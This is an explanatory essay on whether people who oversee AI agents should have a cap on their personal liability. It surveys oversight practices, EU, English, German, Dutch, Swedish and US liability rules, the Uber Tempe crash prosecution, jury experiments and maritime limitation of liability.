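# Should the human overseers of AI agents have a cap on their personal liability?

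## What do overseers of AI agents do, and what would a cap on their liability change?

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal over several steps, chooses at least some of those steps itself, and takes actions such as editing files or making a payment. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses a similar definition in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An agent may have already deleted a file or sent money by mistake before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it.

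Companies therefore assign people, called overseers, to approve, watch or check what their agents do, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, and it usually employs the overseer. When an agent causes harm that an overseer might have stopped, the overseer is an obvious person to blame, and sometimes to sue. A liability cap limits what a person has to pay for a harm, however large the harm is. Whether overseers should have one depends a good deal on how it would affect their oversight. People who risk less money might watch less carefully, or they might do the job better because they are less afraid.

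### The work of overseeing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as the deliberate work of monitoring what a system does and intervening when something needs correcting. Oversight jobs differ in when the overseer does these things and how much she can see at the time.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent stops before an important step and waits for a person to approve or reject it. Engineers at the Chinese company Tencent use a coding agent, CodeBuddy, that can read files freely but needs a person's approval to change one, and the approval lapses at the end of the session. IMDA also describes Dayos, an automation company that sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, mostly things like password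 resets. For about 30%, it diagnoses the fault and drafts a repair, and an engineer must sign off before anything runs. The agent does not touch the riskiest 10%, which include security changes.

Monitoring a running system means following its activity and stepping in when something looks wrong, as when a developer reads a coding agent's log and stops the agent because it is repeating steps without making progress. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that 17 experienced developers, interviewed in the summer of 2025, rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that this was partly sensible, because the developers had split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Twelve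 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings depend heavily on one company's habits.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line of code because colleagues would make decisions that relied on his knowing exactly how it worked. Others let the agent work without restrictions on a prototype and hardly checked the result. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some reviewers check only a sample. At Dayos, a reviewer audits a selection of the automatically closed requests every two weeks. Any mistake has already taken effect by then, which is tolerable there only because the agent isn't allowed to do anything on its own that the company can't reverse.

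An overseer may also supervise from a distance, with power to stop or override the machine. The clearest example is the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not yet mandatory. It keeps a human master responsible for the ship but allows the master to work from an operations centre on land. The master should have an override that is simple, immediately available and independent of the system it controls. Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the code leaves civil and criminal liability open, so it does not settle what the master would owe after a collision.

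Driverless-car companies employ remote staff with less power than that. At the seven companies covered by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, these workers generally do not steer or brake. They answer questions and give approvals when the driving software cannot determine how to proceed. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. On 12 January 2026, one of those vehicles stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was loading children, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*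 (2026), reports that nobody was hit. If the car had hit a child, lawyers would have wanted to know how much was owed in damages for the worker's answer, and who owed it.

An overseer's position also determines which mistakes they can catch. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in its details, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving prompts stop checking them closely. Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm but give them no real power to do so. These conditions affect what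 it is fair to expect of an overseer, and they limit what the threat of having to pay damages could achieve.

### The payment reviewer

The example throughout is an imagined firm that pays bills for its business clients. Its AI agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and proposes payments. An employee reviews the proposals. For each one, her screen shows the supplier, the bank account, the amount and the agent's short explanation. She can release the payment, reject it, or hold it while she opens the original documents or calls the supplier. Holding a payment takes time, the queue keeps growing, and nearly all the proposals are correct.

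Then a fraudster poses as a real supplier and sends new bank details. The agent accepts the change and proposes a payment to the new account, with an explanation that reads like all the others. The reviewer releases the payment. By the time the real supplier asks to be paid, the bank cannot get the payment back, and a client has lost money.

She can also err by holding a genuine payment so long that the supplier stops deliveries and the client loses business. She earns an ordinary salary, and her job requires no professional licence. Her post is not unusual, since IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which companies should consider requiring human approval.

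### Who pays for the loss

The client will want to recover its money, usually through a claim in negligence, which is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, writing about a British expert statement on liability for AI harms, such a claim usually requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. The client would therefore have to show that the reviewer owed it a duty of care, that a reasonable reviewer with the same screen and queue would have stopped the payment, and that her failure to stop it caused the loss. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), Interface's policy brief on liability for AI agents, explains that courts judge reasonable care partly by industry standards and official guidance. If nothing on the screen could have alerted a careful person, the reviewer was not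 negligent and owes nothing, with or without a cap. Gross negligence is an extreme failure of care that stops short of intending the harm, and releasing a whole day's queue unread might qualify.

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm they caused whether or not they were careless, and it usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities. It naturally falls on whoever runs the activity, so the reviewer's own risk of liability comes mainly from negligence.

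The client may well prefer to claim from the firm, which has more money. Vicarious liability allows this by making an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. But the firm may then have a right of recourse against the reviewer, which lets it recover from her what it paid the client. How often employers can use that right, and how often they do, varies between countries.

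Two private arrangements, indemnity and insurance, can reduce what an overseer personally has to pay. An indemnity is a promise by someone else, usually the employer, to pay what a person is held liable for. Insurance spreads the risk more widely, since an insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the losses of a few. But insurance does not always protect the person who made the mistake. Under the British scheme for automated vehicles, as Interface describes it, the insurer compensates the victim promptly and then seeks the money from the party responsible. An overseer whom the policy does not cover could face a claim from the insurer instead of the victim.

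A liability cap is easy to confuse with an indemnity, and also with immunity, which is a rule under which a person cannot be held liable at all for a class of acts. Suppose the reviewer was negligent and the client's loss is large:

| Arrangement | What the reviewer owes | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The whole loss | Nobody, unless the client claims from the firm and the firm seeks no recourse |
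| Liability cap | The loss up to the fixed maximum | The firm, its insurer or the client, depending on the rule |
| Immunity | Nothing | The firm, its insurer or the client, depending on the rule |
| Indemnity | The whole loss, but the firm has promised to pay it for her | The firm, if the promise covers the case and the firm can pay |

Unlike a cap, the indemnity doesn't reduce what the reviewer legally owes. It protects her only if the firm can pay and the wording of its promise covers the loss. If the firm collapses after a huge loss, she loses that protection when she needs it most.

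Immunity removes liability completely, whereas a cap keeps the overseer liable for part of the harm. Immunity also often rests on a different idea. Interface reports that in Britain the person in charge of a self-driving car is not criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode, because that person is not in control. That reasoning fits an overseer like the payment reviewer badly, because the firm employs her to exercise control.

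The part of a loss above the reviewer's cap is the residual liability, and the cap does not by itself determine who bears it. If the firm stays liable in full, the client can still recover everything. If the same limit also protects the firm, the client bears the loss above it. A cap that limited the client's claims against the reviewer but not the firm's right of recourse would be close to worthless to her, since the firm could compensate the client and then recover the full amount from her.

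### What a cap would leave alone

Overseers risk more than damages, and for many of them damages are probably not the main worry. The firm can dismiss the reviewer as soon as the fraud comes to light, without waiting for a court, and her next employer may ask why she left. If she had colluded with the fraudster, prosecutors could charge her, and a cap on damages would not reduce a fine or a prison sentence. Serious carelessness is also a crime in some fields.

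Overseers in licensed professions, such as a radiologist who checks an AI system's findings or a ship's master in an operations centre, can also lose the right to practise. That may cost them more over a working life than any sum a court would order. The same cap would therefore remove more of the threat for some overseers than for others. It might even push deployers towards other sanctions, since a firm that can no longer recover money from its reviewer may be quicker to sack her.

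### Three predictions

One prediction is that a cap makes overseers lax, meaning they take less care than the risk to others warrants. Checking each proposal takes the payment reviewer effort, and the benefit goes mostly to clients she has never met. Liability gives her a personal reason to prevent their losses. With a cap, a disastrous payment costs her no more than a fairly bad one that reaches the cap, so she has less reason to make the phone call that would expose the fraud.

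The opposite prediction is that a cap would improve oversight by reducing defensive behaviour, meaning actions that protect people from blame but do little or nothing for anyone else. A reviewer who could lose her house for releasing one bad payment, but hears only complaints when payments are late, will hold payments she believes are genuine. She will ask for second signatures and write notes for a future judge, which takes up her attention. She may also keep quiet about a near miss that her colleagues could have learned from. On this view, a cap frees her to spend her time on the few proposals that look odd.

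A cap may also change little. Most employees are judgment-proof against a large claim, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages they may owe. Clients and their lawyers know this and pursue the firm instead. The reviewer's savings already limit what anyone can collect from her, so a cap above that level would change nothing except perhaps how much she worries. A cap might also not change her behaviour if she missed the fraud because she had stopped paying attention to the screen after hours of correct proposals, since the amount she could owe may have played no part in her mistake.

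These accounts can each be true of different people, since a well-paid executive has more assets to protect than a clerk. They are also hard to tell apart. IMDA suggests that companies track how often their overseers reject or change what an agent proposes, and treats a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. But if the payment reviewer gets a cap and starts rejecting fewer payments, she may have become careless, or she may have stopped blocking payments that were fine. To find out which, one has to count the bad payments she let through and the good ones she held up, both before and after the cap.

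## What can an overseer be made to pay today?

No legislature seems to have passed a general rule on what an AI agent's overseer owes when the agent causes harm. Liability depends mostly on older negligence and employment law, which varies a good deal between countries. One careless approval might cost an employee nothing in Sweden, a few months' pay in Germany and, in theory, everything she owns in England.

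### European duties fall on companies

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers and deployers. A provider develops a high-risk AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable her to remain aware of automation bias, which is hard to ensure because the provider may never meet her.

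Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, report serious incidents, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article puts a duty on the overseer personally. If she ignores an obvious malfunction, her employer may be in breach of the Act, and any fine goes to the employer. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors but not the people who work for them. A self-employed person who uses a high-risk system in her business is herself a deployer, so she has these duties and can be fined for breaching them.

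These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Ordinary invoice processing is not on the Annex III list, so the payment reviewer's agent is probably not high-risk. In fields where the Act does apply, Article 26 may help overseers indirectly, because a reviewer accused of carelessness could point to her employer's breach if she had no training and more cases than she could review.

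Product liability law also makes parties other than the overseer liable. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Importers, makers of defective components and some distributors and online platforms can also be liable, but an employee who approves an agent's actions is not any of these parties. The payment reviewer's client could not claim under the directive anyway, because it compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used solely for professional purposes.

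The directive matters more when an overseer's mistake leads to an injury. If a defective agent and a careless overseer together cause the injury, then under Article 13 the manufacturer can't owe the victim less because the overseer was also at fault. But the directive doesn't change national rules on recourse, so a manufacturer that has paid the victim may try to recover part of the money from the overseer or her employer. The victim can also sue her for negligence under national law. Article 15 bars member states from limiting a manufacturer's liability to the victim. It doesn't mention overseers, so it doesn't seem to stop a country from capping what they owe.

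Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market on or after that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. The EU also planned a separate directive on liability for AI but dropped it, so each country's courts still decide whether an overseer was negligent.

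### The English position

The fullest guidance in England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published on 7 July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that issues expert statements on how English law applies to new technology. The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

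In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Tom Whittaker, a solicitor in the expert group that the drafters consulted, summarises the statement's view of professionals. Doctors, lawyers and architects owe the same duty of reasonable skill and care when they use AI as in the rest of their work. A professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, or for failing to test or validate its output. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) also lists failure to supervise as a possible ground. A professional could even be liable for not using AI if competent colleagues would have used it, so a radiologist who distrusts a system cannot always protect herself by switching it off.

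For employees, the statement's most important point is that a company can be vicariously liable for an employee who used an AI system carelessly, but not for what the system itself does, because the system is not a legal person and commits no legal wrong. This gives a victim's lawyer a reason to look for a careless employee. If the lawyer can show that the payment reviewer was negligent, the firm must pay even if its managers did everything properly. The reviewer's conduct may then be examined at trial even though nobody is seeking money from her.

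The client can also sue the company for breach of contract, or argue that its managers were negligent in how they set up the work. Some organisations also owe a non-delegable duty, which they cannot pass to somebody else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks such an organisation is likely to be liable when AI causes harm that the organisation had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. A patient harmed in this way has less need to prove that a particular doctor was careless.

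Oversight can also create liability. The statement's section on defamation treats people as publishers of an AI-generated statement if they took part in or authorised its publication, and manual review before publication makes them more likely to count as publishers. A company that cares only about its legal exposure might therefore decide to check less.

### When the employer wants its money back

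For an employee, a claim by the employer can matter more than a claim by the victim. This is especially true for the payment reviewer, because her mistake cost the client money without injuring anyone or damaging property. In both Germany and England, a negligence claim for purely financial loss is harder to win. An English client would generally have to show that the reviewer had personally taken on responsibility to it, which is unlikely if the client dealt only with the firm. The client would normally claim against the firm under their contract instead, and the firm would then decide whether to claim against her.

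German labour courts limit what the firm could recover from an employee. They developed these limits from the Civil Code's provision on shared fault (Lelley and Ahmed, 2024). An employee who was only slightly negligent pays nothing. For ordinary negligence, employer and employee share the loss, and for gross negligence or intent the employee normally bears all of it. These rules once covered only inherently dangerous work. A 1994 Federal Labour Court decision extended them to other work, according to *Arbeitnehmerhaftung*, a guide by the railway union EVG.

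The employee's share after ordinary negligence depends on the circumstances, including how long she has worked there and how reliable she has been. Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, suggests that half might be reasonable in some cases. An employer that could have insured the risk but did not is treated as if it had the insurance. If the loss is far out of proportion to her salary, her share generally stops at about three months' pay. Suppose the payment reviewer earns €3,000 a month and a fraudulent payment costs the firm €200,000. Half would be €100,000, but the three-month rule of thumb would limit her share to about €9,000. German employees already have something close to a liability cap, though judges apply it case by case and no statute fixes the amount.

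A grossly negligent overseer risks having to pay more, but German courts sometimes limit the amount. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court decided the case of a part-time cleaner at a radiology practice who tried to silence an MRI scanner's alarm and pressed the emergency button that shuts down the magnet. The repair cost about €31,000. The court found her grossly negligent but ordered her to pay only €3,840, a year's wages from the job. Some public employees have stronger protection. A collective agreement reproduced by Haufe, a German legal publisher, makes municipal staff liable only for intent and gross negligence.

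These rules mainly govern what happens between employer and employee. A victim who can establish a negligence claim may still sue the employee for the full loss. In an example from Norton Rose Fulbright's *To what extent can employers be held vicariously liable* (2016), a forklift driver damages a customer's car, causing a €200,000 loss, and is directly liable to the customer. The driver can require the employer to cover its share of the loss if the employer is still solvent.

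Dutch law is more generous to employees. An employee who causes damage at work generally owes the employer nothing, whether the damage is to the employer's property or to a third party whom the employer had to compensate. The law firm CMS lists intent and deliberate recklessness among the exceptions. Recklessness is deliberate only if the employee was aware of the danger, so a reviewer who approved a bad payment because she was tired would not normally meet that test.

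Sweden goes further than Germany and the Netherlands, because its limit on employees' liability also applies when the victim sues the employee directly. Under the Tort Liability Act of 1972, an employee who causes damage through carelessness at work is liable only if there are exceptional reasons. A court considers what the employee did, the employee's position, the victim's interests and the other circumstances. The employer pays instead. Swedish law therefore already gives an employee who oversees AI agents most of the protection a cap would, although it sets no maximum amount and does not mention AI.

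English law starts from the opposite position. In 1949 a lorry driver, Martin Lister, reversed into his father, who worked with him at Romford Ice and Cold Storage. The company was vicariously liable, and its insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the company's name. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the son had broken an implied promise in his employment contract to drive with reasonable care. He had to repay the compensation, even though the company's insurance had covered it.

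The decision alarmed employers and unions, and British insurers informally agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. In *Morris v Ford Motor Co* (1973), the Court of Appeal also stopped a contractor from using Ford's name to sue a careless Ford employee. Yet *Lister* is still the law, so an English payment reviewer relies on her employer and its insurer choosing not to sue her. If either changes its mind, she could owe the whole €200,000.

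In the United States, the rule varies by state. California requires employers to indemnify employees for losses they incur doing their jobs. In many other states, an employer may in principle recover losses from a careless employee, though the lawsuit would usually cost more than the employee could pay.

### Two laws for people who supervise vehicles

Britain and Germany both have rules for people who supervise automated vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of user-in-charge, a person who sits in the vehicle and could take control but is not driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, she is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle issues a transition demand, a signal to take over, she becomes responsible as an ordinary driver once the time allowed for the handover has passed, whether or not she has touched the wheel. Throughout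 the journey she also keeps duties unrelated to how the vehicle drives, such as making sure it is insured.

The user-in-charge is a poor model for the payment reviewer because she does not have to watch the road while the car drives itself. The immunity also covers only prosecution, so it does not affect the insurer's right to recover its money. For vehicles with nobody in charge on board, the Act makes a licensed company responsible for oversight.

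Germany's rules, in force since 2021, fit remote overseers more closely. Its Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles on approved routes if a "technical supervisor" is available, a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot resolve a situation alone. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly. She must assess the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, shut the vehicle down when the system indicates that this is necessary, respond to fault reports, and contact the passengers if the vehicle stops itself for safety.

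In Germany, when a driverless vehicle injures someone, its keeper, usually the company that runs it, is strictly liable up to a statutory maximum of €10 million for deaths and injuries. A victim who sues the technical supervisor must prove that she was careless, whereas an ordinary driver is presumed to be at fault and has to prove otherwise. If the victim succeeds, the supervisor's liability is unlimited, unlike the keeper's strict liability. The legislature dealt with this by requiring the keeper to buy liability insurance that also covers the supervisor. Shipping conventions, by contrast, generally let crew members share the shipowner's limit.

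### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

The best-known case against a human overseer arose from a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to brake or steer if something went wrong. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour and killed her.

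The US National Transportation Safety Board found serious faults in Uber's system. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed its response for a second, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking after false alarms. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving.

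Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. The cars filmed their operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings and so had little idea how attentive the operators were. Investigators found that Vasquez was looking down while the television programme *The Voice* was streaming on her phone, and that she looked up only about a second before the impact. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages on another device. The safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her more slowly.

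It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The criminal case concerned only Vasquez. In 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

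Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash, for an undisclosed sum. A cap on Vasquez's civil liability would have made little or no difference to her, because it would not have protected her from five years of investigation and prosecution, the possibility of prison, or a conviction.

### Does the nearest human absorb the blame?

Critics see cases like this one as examples of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, who had only limited control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear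 plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

The Vasquez case partly fits this argument. Uber designed the software, disabled the backup brakes and removed the second operator, yet prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat. But Elish's idea is strongest where the operator could not realistically have prevented the harm, and Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a clear instruction to watch the road. Uber also faced consequences. The safety board criticised it in detail, Arizona suspended its testing, and it paid the family. In this case the crumple zone protected the company much better from criminal punishment than from financial loss.

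Experiments can test whether people generally judge overseers this way, which a single prosecution cannot show. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Depending on the version, the radiologist had worked alone, had used an AI system that also missed the abnormality, or had disagreed with an AI system that found it.

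In the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, 73% did. The lung-cancer case followed the same pattern, with 65%, 64% and 79%. This is weaker than Elish's claim, since participants were not noticeably harsher towards a radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake, though they hardly excused her either.

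Participants who were told how often the AI's positive findings were false alarms judged the radiologist less harshly for overruling it. In the brain-bleed case, this information lowered the share who sided with the patient from 73% to 49%, though the effect was much smaller for lung cancer. An overseer who has to reject many false warnings would therefore benefit from a record of how many there were.

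In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor followed or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Overseers who expect jurors to judge the same way may conclude that agreeing with the AI is usually safer for them, even when they have doubts.

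Neither experiment put the AI's maker on trial, so participants could not divide the blame. A third, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), did ask participants to divide it, between a driver and an automated car. When only one had erred, participants mostly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the car less than the driver. This is the clearest experimental support for Elish's argument. However, all three studies used short written cases, while real jurors hear experts for days and argue with one another before they decide.

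A real jury divided blame in a similar way in Miami in August 2025. George McGee had been driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million and put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee's share came to about $86 million, but the verdict did not oblige him to pay it because he had already settled with the victims. The jury was not lenient towards Tesla, which it also ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

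### How often does an overseer face ruin?

Nobody seems to have counted the damages awards against people who oversee AI, and Whittaker notes that very few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts. The closest count concerns outside directors, who supervise companies without managing them day to day. Black, Cheffins and Klausner's *Outside Director Liability* (2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets, despite thousands of lawsuits. Directors usually have insurance and indemnities that a payment reviewer may lack, but they also have far more money for a claimant to pursue.

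An overseer with no employer to share the damages can owe a very large sum, as McGee's $86 million share shows. An employed overseer is much safer while her employer can pay. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), a house buyer sued an employed surveyor over a careless valuation. His employer had gone bankrupt and its insurance had ended, so the buyer could recover from neither. The Court of Appeal held the surveyor personally liable because he had prepared and signed the report as a professional on whom the buyer relied. A radiologist or engineer who signs off an agent's work in her own name could also be held personally liable, and so could a freelance reviewer with no employer.

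An ordinary employee such as the payment reviewer looks very unlikely to face a ruinous civil award. In Sweden and the Netherlands, the law nearly rules this out unless she was reckless or worse. In Germany, she would generally face one only if she was grossly negligent, or if a victim sued her after her employer had gone bankrupt. In England and much of the United States, the risk is probably just as small in practice, but that is because employers and insurers choose not to sue. A cap at a few months' pay would therefore add little to a Swedish reviewer's protection, while an English reviewer would gain a legal right to protection that now rests on custom. The cap would most help freelancers and professionals who sign in their own names.

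## How do limits on liability work at sea, and have they made anyone careless?

Shipping has probably had more experience of liability caps than any other industry. English law has limited what shipowners owe since 1733, and a marine pilot who wrecks a jetty in a British harbour today owes little more than £1,000. The shipowner's limit depends on the size of the ship and is usually in the millions, and victims are not compensated for losses above it. The pilot's limit protects one worker and leaves the shipowner liable for the damage, so it is much closer to the cap an AI overseer might get.

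### From tonnage to a sum of money

Many seafaring countries, though not the United States, apply the *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims* (1976), as amended by a 1996 protocol. It allows the owner, charterer, manager and operator of a seagoing ship, as well as salvors and liability insurers, to limit their liability. The limit applies to most claims that follow an accident, including those for deaths, injuries, damaged harbours and lost cargo. Separate rules govern nuclear damage and oil spills from tankers.

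The sum does not depend on how rich the owner is or how much harm the ship did. It depends on gross tonnage, a measure of the ship's internal volume. There is one amount for deaths and injuries and another, half as large, for property and most other losses. Both are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit that the International Monetary Fund calculates from a basket of currencies. The limits rose by 51% in 2015, according to Gaskell (2022), in *LLMC 1996*, a long published lecture by a professor of maritime law. The rate per ton falls as ships get bigger. For a ship of 50,000 tons, the property limit on the 2015 scale works out like this:

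| Part of the tonnage | Rate | Amount (SDR) |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 tons | Fixed sum | 1,510,000 |
| Next 28,000 tons | 604 per ton | 16,912,000 |
| Last 20,000 tons | 453 per ton | 9,060,000 |
| Total | | 27,482,000 |

That was about $35 million at the exchange rate of September 2022. The limit for deaths and injuries would be twice that, about 55 million SDR.

The owner, or more often its insurer, can pay these sums into court or guarantee them, with interest from the date of the accident. This creates a limitation fund, which the claimants share in proportion to their proven losses. If the ship causes 100 million SDR of property damage and no injuries, each claimant receives about 27% of its loss.

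If there are also 70 million SDR of claims for deaths and injuries, the injured and the bereaved first share the 55 million set aside for them. Their unpaid 15 million is then added to the property claims on the other 27.5 million, which covers about 24% of each claim. In total, the injured and the bereaved recover roughly 84% of what they lost, and the property owners recover 24%. The victims or their own insurers bear the rest of the loss.

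### How an owner loses the limit

Article 4 removes a person's limit if the claimant proves that the person's own act or omission caused the loss, and that the person either intended the loss or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and neither is gross negligence, under an interpretation that member states agreed at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in 2021. For example, an owner who sent a ship out knowing that its steering would probably fail in the harbour may lose the limit, but an owner who only should have realised that the steering was failing keeps it.

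The states that negotiated the convention deliberately made the limit hard to break. Under the older British rule, an owner lost the limit if its own fault had contributed to the accident, and in practice the owner had to show that it had not. Gaskell explains that shipowners and their insurers pressed for the stricter test, supposedly in exchange for higher limits. English judges now treat the limit as practically unbreakable.

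Article 4 does not specify whose recklessness counts when the owner is a company. English courts look to the people who make the decisions an individual owner would make, usually the company's board of directors or the board of a management firm. A company therefore doesn't normally lose its limit because an officer on the bridge was reckless, although the officer can lose his own. If lawmakers copied this for AI, a deployer could keep its cap even after its overseer had lost hers.

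### The American law and the *Dali*

The United States still applies its Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, which caps a shipowner's liability at the value of the ship after the accident plus the pending freight, roughly what the owner was due to earn from the voyage. A worse wreck therefore leaves less money for the victims. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, its owner limited its liability in the American courts to $97,772, the value of the 14 remaining lifeboats and some advance freight. Gaskell estimates that the British limit, based on tonnage, would have been about $2.7 million. Congress later added a minimum for deaths and injuries.

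The American limit is easier to lose than the convention's. To use it, an owner must prove that the fault that caused the accident was outside its "privity or knowledge". Courts may treat a company as having known what its managers should have discovered. The Act also does not protect masters, officers and sailors when victims sue them personally.

A recent disaster shows how much the test matters. On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power twice while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six construction workers. Federal prosecutors put the economic loss at $5 billion or more. Within a week of the collapse, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. Maryland and the bereaved families objected that Synergy was not an owner and so could not use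 the Act. Insurance Journal's *Maryland Reaches Settlement With Ship Owner, Operator Over Bridge Collapse* (2026) reports that the judge still let Synergy argue its case at trial.

That trial was due in June 2026, but the companies settled the largest claims before it began. Maryland accepted $2.25 billion (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026), about 51 times the limit the companies had sought. The companies also settled with the workers' families for undisclosed sums. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* reports that only 10 of the original 54 claims remained by August.

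On 25 August the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims, relying on a 1927 Supreme Court decision rather than the 1851 Act. That decision generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses when an accident has damaged somebody else's property, so dockworkers who had lost wages and a sugar company whose business had suffered got nothing. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the surviving claims concern a city water main, the county's waterways and shoreline, and four lots of cargo. The court had still not decided whether the two companies could limit their liability.

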